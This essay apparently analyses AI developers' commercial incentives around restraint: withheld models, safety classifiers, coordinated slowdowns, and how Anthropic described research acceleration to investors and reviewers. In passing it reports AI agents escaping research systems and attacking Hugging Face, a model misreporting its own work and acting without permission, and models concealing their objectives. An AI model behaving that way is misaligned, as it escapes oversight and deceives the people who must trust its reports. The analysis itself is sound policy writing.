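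Anthropic faced this problem with Fable 5, which sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Customers complained about the refusals, the cost and a requirement that Anthropic store their data. On 1 September the company released versions that it said would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic also introduced a way to monitor business customers without storing their data.

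Those percentages could come from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one. In the example above, 85% fewer false alarms would leave 6,000 honest users interrupted instead of 40,000. Safety would be unchanged if the classifier still caught 190 malicious users, but if it now caught only 150, customers would have gained convenience while other people faced more risk. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how many harmful requests get through before and after the change.

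On the same day, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its forthcoming Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Axios found Anthropic's message commercially friendly and OpenAI's more sober, which reversed their usual roles. The companies' recent troubles explain why they moved in opposite directions better than the wish to please investors alone, since both were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had been hearing from annoyed customers, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

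Diverting requests can also hurt a model's public ranking. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it advertised a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. It pointed out that Fable's published results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). OpenAI's own stricter safeguards could also interfere with legitimate security testing (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

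### What restraint earns

Holding a model back also brings commercial returns. Some of these would exist even if the model were harmless, so earning them does not show that the company's warning was true.

Avoiding accidents is the benefit of holding a model back that depends most clearly on real danger, because a harmless model would cause no such losses. Rolfes expected rogue behaviour by AI agents to cost investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, security spending, slower launches and lost trust. A delay that costs $680 million in profit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by about seven percentage points. The company has no commercial reason to count damage that other people would bear, unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

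Large customers may trust a company more for being careful. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Anthropic's approach to Mythos "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Holding back a harmless model could earn the same trust, but only until the partners' own security teams discovered that it was harmless.

A developer can also charge more for a restricted model. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models. Customers will pay such a premium for a scarce and very useful model whether or not it is dangerous, although in hacking, usefulness and danger are hard to separate. But the premium is unlikely to make up for the revenue lost by not releasing the model generally. To bring in $1.5 billion over 60 days, the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing would have had to spend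 about $7.5 million each. Only about 1,000 of Anthropic's customers spend $1 million or more a year.

Withholding a model also saves computing power, whether or not the model is dangerous. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely. If all its chips are already in use, launching a new model means serving less of an old one. Suppose an hour of chip time earns $10 with the old model and $12 with the new one. Withholding the new model then costs $2 an hour, and the $1.5 billion estimate is far too high because it assumes that Anthropic has spare chips.

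The prices fit Whaling's explanation. Mythos 5 cost 60% less than the Preview, so Anthropic may have waited until it had a model it could afford to run for everyone. But if Anthropic had only been short of chips, it could have sold access to the highest bidders, and it instead gave away $100 million of access. Scarcity probably made the restriction less expensive for Anthropic, but it probably wasn't the only reason for it.

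Having fewer users also gives rivals fewer chances to copy the model by training on its answers. Price alone would not stop them, since a competitor could buy a billion tokens of Fable 5's output for $50,000. Limiting access to organisations the developer chooses is a much stronger barrier. This benefit, too, would exist even if the model were harmless, as long as it was good enough to be worth copying.

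A developer can use a model internally while holding it back from the public. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, fifteen weeks before the public could buy anything similar. If the model made its engineers faster, the company gained a lead in building the next one, whether or not Mythos Preview was dangerous. How much a developer sacrifices by holding a model back therefore depends partly on whether it also stops using the model internally.

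### The Astra decisions

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and it paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI was therefore following its own policy, whereas Anthropic's policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

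Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Mythos Preview is a better candidate if slowing a model includes withholding it from the public. The August delay was new in that OpenAI restricted its own research.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. At that rate, a company spending $1 billion on computing for such work would pay around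 $200 million more for monitoring, and this expense would continue after the pause ended.

These measures are easier to explain as repairs than as a way to save chips or use a better model privately, because they interrupted the private use. Hundreds of agents had just escaped from OpenAI's research systems, and the company could not safely continue until it had fixed those systems.

The delay to the launch was short, with less than four weeks between the warning and the release. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released the model to select customers, with wider access to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*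 (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

The delay may have cost OpenAI little in sales. By 11 September so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI probably would not have had the chips to serve many more customers in August.

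### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release.

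Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, was probably a modest sacrifice for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models the week before. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 5% to annual revenue of $40 billion, six weeks without it cost about $230 million, or a little over 2% of OpenAI's third-quarter sales.

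The faults that OpenAI described would also have bothered customers. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts wants to know what the agent did, and does not want it signing up for outside services on its own. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Skill at hacking is different, because many buyers would pay for it and strangers would suffer most of the harm. The decision to shelve Astra is good evidence that OpenAI tests its models seriously, but weaker evidence that it would give up sales to protect people who are not its customers.

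OpenAI did not charge more after holding a model back. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Price competition evidently affected the price more than any reputation for danger or care that OpenAI had gained in the meantime.

Some restricted releases were less voluntary. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI attributes its September pause to the escaped agent, but Florida's lawsuit also gave it a legal reason to look careful.

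In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for more safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Waiting is worth more than usual for an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall it after release. The delay also lost OpenAI few direct sales, since it intended to give the model away. Developers such as Moonshot, which depend on open releases to win users quickly, have more to lose from a delay.

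### Why companies prefer to slow down together

The costs above depend heavily on what competitors do. In a simple example, developers A and B have equally good models. A developer that slows down loses $1 billion in postponed sales. It also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $2 billion to each developer, since an accident at one would bring lawsuits, regulation and public anger on both. If only one slows down, it loses $3 billion of business to the other. In each cell, the first number is A's gain in billions of dollars compared with neither slowing down, and the second is B's.

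| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A carries on | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If developer B carries on, developer A gets −2 by slowing down and 0 by carrying on. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 5 by carrying on. A does better by carrying on in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 0 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

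Let r be what a company itself gains from its own restraint, d the cost of its delay, and s the business it loses if only it slows down. Slowing down alone is worthwhile if

r > d + s,

whatever the rival does. A joint slowdown is worthwhile if 2r > d, because each company then benefits from the other's caution as well as its own. With d at 1 and s at 3, a company will slow down by itself only if r is above 4, but it will favour a joint slowdown if r is above 0.5. Between those values it needs some assurance about its rival.

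Developers have said much the same in their own policies. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's revised framework also ties the company's efforts to those of its competitors. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked for collective action by developers and government measures "that shift incentives". In the example, shifting incentives would mean changing the numbers in the table.

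Altman said in September that the turn towards safety would have a downside, but that it was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Because that confidence also benefits Anthropic, Google and Meta, even if they do nothing to earn it, OpenAI has a good reason to want everyone to slow down but a much weaker reason to do so first.

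### What the companies did

In August OpenAI nevertheless slowed down without waiting for its main rival to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Based on the numbers in the table, OpenAI should have continued training too.

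The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's r was unusually high that month. After the Hugging Face incident, a second escape would have been disastrous for OpenAI in particular. The company also risked losing staff. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without a pause. A company keeps the whole benefit of retaining its researchers but shares the benefit of public confidence with its rivals.

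The pause was also limited, with OpenAI stopping one stage of training for two weeks and delaying a launch by a few more, so d and s were small. Anthropic's later measures were similar in scale: a six-week delay in training its next model and a 14-day wait before using new models for research. Neither company has voluntarily kept an excellent model off the market for many months while a rival sold an equally good one. They have acted alone when they could bear the commercial loss, and have asked other developers to join them in longer delays.

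Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September. By October he was explaining to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" on getting every frontier developer to agree. In a November essay, OpenAI asked for shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind, but did not say who would enforce them.

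Developers can sometimes keep promises to slow down without outside enforcement, because they compete repeatedly. Suppose each company would respond to a broken promise by never slowing down again. A company that breaks its promise then earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps it earns 3 every round. Keeping the promise is better if the company values each round at more than 40% of the one before. But this works only if companies can detect each other's cheating, which is hard because training happens in private. It also fails if one round of cheating could produce a lead so large that the rival's response no longer matters.

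### When restraint needs enforcement

Holding a model back has paid for itself, or nearly so, when the model had a fault that would have driven customers away, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, or when the developer had just suffered an accident. It also costs little revenue when chips are scarce or no competitor has a similar model. Both conditions applied to Anthropic in early April, though its lead over OpenAI lasted only about two weeks. A company in any of these positions needs little outside pressure to hold a model back, and it deserves less credit for sacrifice when it does.

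The hard case is a model that customers want, that mainly endangers other people, and that a rival is ready to match. Here r is small because others bear most of the harm, and s is large. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 for carrying on would make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 4. Making the developer pay for the harm it causes others would also work, because it would raise r.

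In August the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models, fine their developers and restrict their sale in Europe, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, backs a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models. The bill would make a slowdown easier to carry out, but would not give a company a reason to begin one.

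Enforcement also has to cover a developer's rivals. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June and then asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6, it dealt with one company at a time, by letter and by request. A developer that has to slow down while its competitors carry on gets the worst outcome in the table, even if the restriction is sensible. A rule that binds every American developer solves this problem only within the United States, and customers who want a cheaper or less restricted model can already download one from China.

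## Whether investors and safety reviewers are told the same thing

Any rule that makes developers slow down needs a threshold of capability or research speed, and regulators depend largely on developers to report when they have reached it. Investors reward fast progress, so a developer that reports faster research can raise more money, but it may also take on more duties. It therefore has an incentive to describe its research as faster to investors than to safety reviewers.

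### Private and public statements

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a speaker who would mislead each of two listeners in private may tell the truth when both are listening.

Suppose a developer's research is either fast or slow, nobody can check which, and lying carries no penalty. The table shows what the developer gains or loses, in billions of dollars, if its listeners believe the research is fast rather than slow.

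| | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research really is fast | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Research is really slow | +3 | −4 | −1 |

A slow developer gains less from impressing investors than a fast one does, because its results will soon disappoint them. If developers can speak to each audience privately, both kinds tell investors that their research is fast and regulators that it is slow, so neither audience learns anything. If a developer has to make one statement to both audiences, a fast developer gains 2 by saying it is fast and a slow one would lose 1 by pretending to be fast, so both tell the truth.

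This works only while the two pressures roughly balance. If investors' rewards rose to 8 and 5, perhaps because a share sale was approaching, even a slow developer would gain 1 by claiming to be fast. If the burden of the duties rose to 7 instead, every developer would claim to be slow.

An extra listener can also make a speaker less honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons called subversion. Suppose a fast developer would gain 2 by privately telling a regulator the truth, because the regulator would help protect its models from theft, while a slow developer would lose 1 by claiming to be fast. The regulator can then believe what it hears. But if the claim were public and rivals responded by speeding up, reducing the developer's payoff by 3, a fast developer would also claim to be slow. Ding's model of confidential warnings rests on a similar idea.

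### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. According to Nolan, risks to the business take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own research. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

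Mowshowitz thought the S-1 still played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI do the research that produces better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic thus told investors that the same process was both a serious danger and essential to the business. Regulators can read both statements too, so here the company gave both audiences the same message.

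Anthropic was also frank about how little it would do alone. Mowshowitz found that the company committed to embedded evaluators but made the rest of its plan for slowing down depend on the whole industry. In its safety framework, Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from its recommendations for all developers, citing the limits of what any single developer can do. A month after the S-1, Amodei announced that the company would try the 14-day wait by itself. This was more than investors had been led to expect, but probably too little to affect the company's value much.

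Anthropic also warned that its political positions could provoke investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company still expected to continue its advocacy. A company that wanted only to reassure investors would have preferred to promise silence, although Anthropic could hardly have hidden its public advocacy.

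### Whether research had doubled in speed

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic.

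In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

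METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic did warn readers of the public version that it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, so although the public wording was accurate about the central estimate, it was misleading about how close that estimate was to the threshold.

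METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models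 might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra explains how this could be consistent with progress only doubling. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding new methods also takes both labour and computing power for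 experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research accelerates.

A developer could tell investors that AI makes its staff 12 times as fast and tell a regulator that progress has not quite doubled, without lying to either, because the two figures measure different things. A rule requiring developers to give both audiences the same statement would not help much unless it also specified the measure.

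### Five descriptions of the same threshold

By mid-November Anthropic had described its position to several audiences.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two |
| August | Private version, read by METR | It might plausibly have done so |
| 2 November | First amended S-1 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
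| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended S-1 | The company had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the last statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also counted progress that Anthropic expected from later models.

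The facts may also have changed between August and November, and METR published its findings between the two amendments. Cotra had already concluded from those findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's work, the company's lawyers or new internal results prompted the change.

The two August versions are more revealing because they described the same research at the same time. METR, which could check the figures, got a fuller account than the public, which could not. Protecting secrets from rivals is a poor explanation for this difference. A rival would not learn how to go faster from knowing that the speed-up might exceed two, but it could learn that Anthropic was ahead, which is enough to provoke pursuit in Ding's model.

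In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety framework, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. This resembles subversion, because Anthropic would show METR evidence that it would not show if its own rivals could also see it. The concern about rivals is plausible, but it also allows Anthropic to keep embarrassing details private, and readers cannot tell how often it did so.

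### Models the public never sees

Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the released models could be read as showing the old rate of progress with a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased models made that reading untenable. One was "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August. According to The Innermost Loop (2026), it was more powerful than Mythos 5 and the company had no plans to release it.

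California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should describe how they use their models, including to build other models. But neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

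One proposal would have developers report benchmark scores for internal models at least every 90 days. They would also disclose how much of their internal computing these models use, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Auditors and regulators would get the details, but the public would get only summaries, because a visible shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to do the same.

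With separate versions, a developer can again tell each audience something different. It has much less opportunity to do so if an evaluator can read both versions and say publicly how they differ, as METR did with the August report.

METR's independence from Anthropic has limits. It received free tokens but no payment, and it kept control of its conclusions. However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to use the unreleased models. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism.

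So far METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR accepted the claim on other grounds. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In a narrower October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. Anthropic made no redactions, which suggests that it did not want only flattering reviews.

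Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would let Congress see the evidence without revealing it to rivals, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has also given two accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own AI progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called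 recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

AI can contribute a lot without raising the overall rate of progress. If it supplied a third of this year's progress while the contribution from every other source fell by a third, the index would rise at the same rate as before. The October report and the interview could then both be accurate. They are harder to reconcile on the causes of the latest gains, unless Kavukcuoglu was talking about work done after the report. Someone who heard only the interview would think Google's research was accelerating more than someone who read only the report would.

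OpenAI's statements to investors cannot yet be compared in this way. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that in June OpenAI said it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 and that a listing "may be a while". Mowshowitz thought METR's findings about Anthropic matched what both companies had been saying about the pace of research. If California's allegations are true, investigators with legal powers learned of far more losses of control at OpenAI than customers did.

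### What a misleading claim can cost

A company that misleads investors in a share sale takes a larger legal risk than one that exaggerates at a product launch. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in the sale can sue over a significant false statement or omission in the registration statement, which includes the S-1, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If a company sold $50 billion of shares at $100 each and they had fallen to $70 when buyers sued, it could owe up to $15 billion, minus any part of the fall it could prove had another cause. Its directors and banks can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

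The law also restricts publicity before a share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June under a rule that allows little more than a bare notice, and gave neither a price nor a number of shares. In 2004 Google had to add its founders' Playboy interview to its prospectus. Companies may still publish ordinary factual information for customers, so Anthropic could continue to release models and system cards while it prepared to sell shares. A launch announcement written for software engineers can also impress investors.

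US authorities have punished false claims about AI, mostly in simple cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. A year later prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when people were completing them by hand. Investigators can establish who filled in an order form, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer misrepresented the speed of its research when reasonable methods produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

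Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October left the price blank. In *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, Revell (2026) expected the shares to start trading on the Nasdaq later in the year. The sale went ahead in November, according to DMNews. Buyers generally have one year after discovering a misstatement to sue, and never more than three years after the sale, so Anthropic could face claims over its filing until late 2029.

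### Why the list of risks reveals little about belief

These penalties encourage a company to mention every risk it can think of. Securities rules require it to describe the significant ones. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger it left out, but are unlikely to sue over too many warnings. A company that considered extinction very unlikely might still list it as a risk on its lawyers' advice. The S-1's existential warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Their public statements are better evidence, as are warnings from staff who gave up shares.

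Specific admissions are more informative than general warnings, because a company can give a general warning without making them. Anthropic could have warned of misaligned AI without saying that its own models had become better at concealing their objectives, a trait unlikely to appeal to customers.

A warning can also mislead if a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting security failures as a future risk when it allegedly already knew of one. Once Anthropic had decided that it met its research threshold, continuing to tell investors that it "may imminently" do so would have been risky. The threat of lawsuits may therefore be why investors received a clearer statement than the public had in August.

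### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's unusual structure is supposed to reduce pressure from investors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three main parts. First, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Second, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Third, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters.

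Someone who bought every other voting share would therefore still have only 49.9% of those votes. Investors cannot easily replace Anthropic's leaders for delaying a model or admitting that a safety threshold has been met, so those leaders risk less by being honest.

Anthropic still has financial reasons to impress investors. It has roughly $895 billion of commitments to meet and pays its staff partly in shares. The founders' special share carries no right to profits, but their other shares gain value when the company does. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how a benefit corporation's directors balance competing interests, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release cannot sue on that basis.

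Anthropic's trust is the body best placed to resist commercial pressure, but Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. He thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and expected it to gain real control only after enough founders had left. Until then, how openly Anthropic reports its progress will depend mainly on the founders. Meta's record under Mark Zuckerberg, who has similar voting power, suggests that founder control does not by itself make a developer open about danger.
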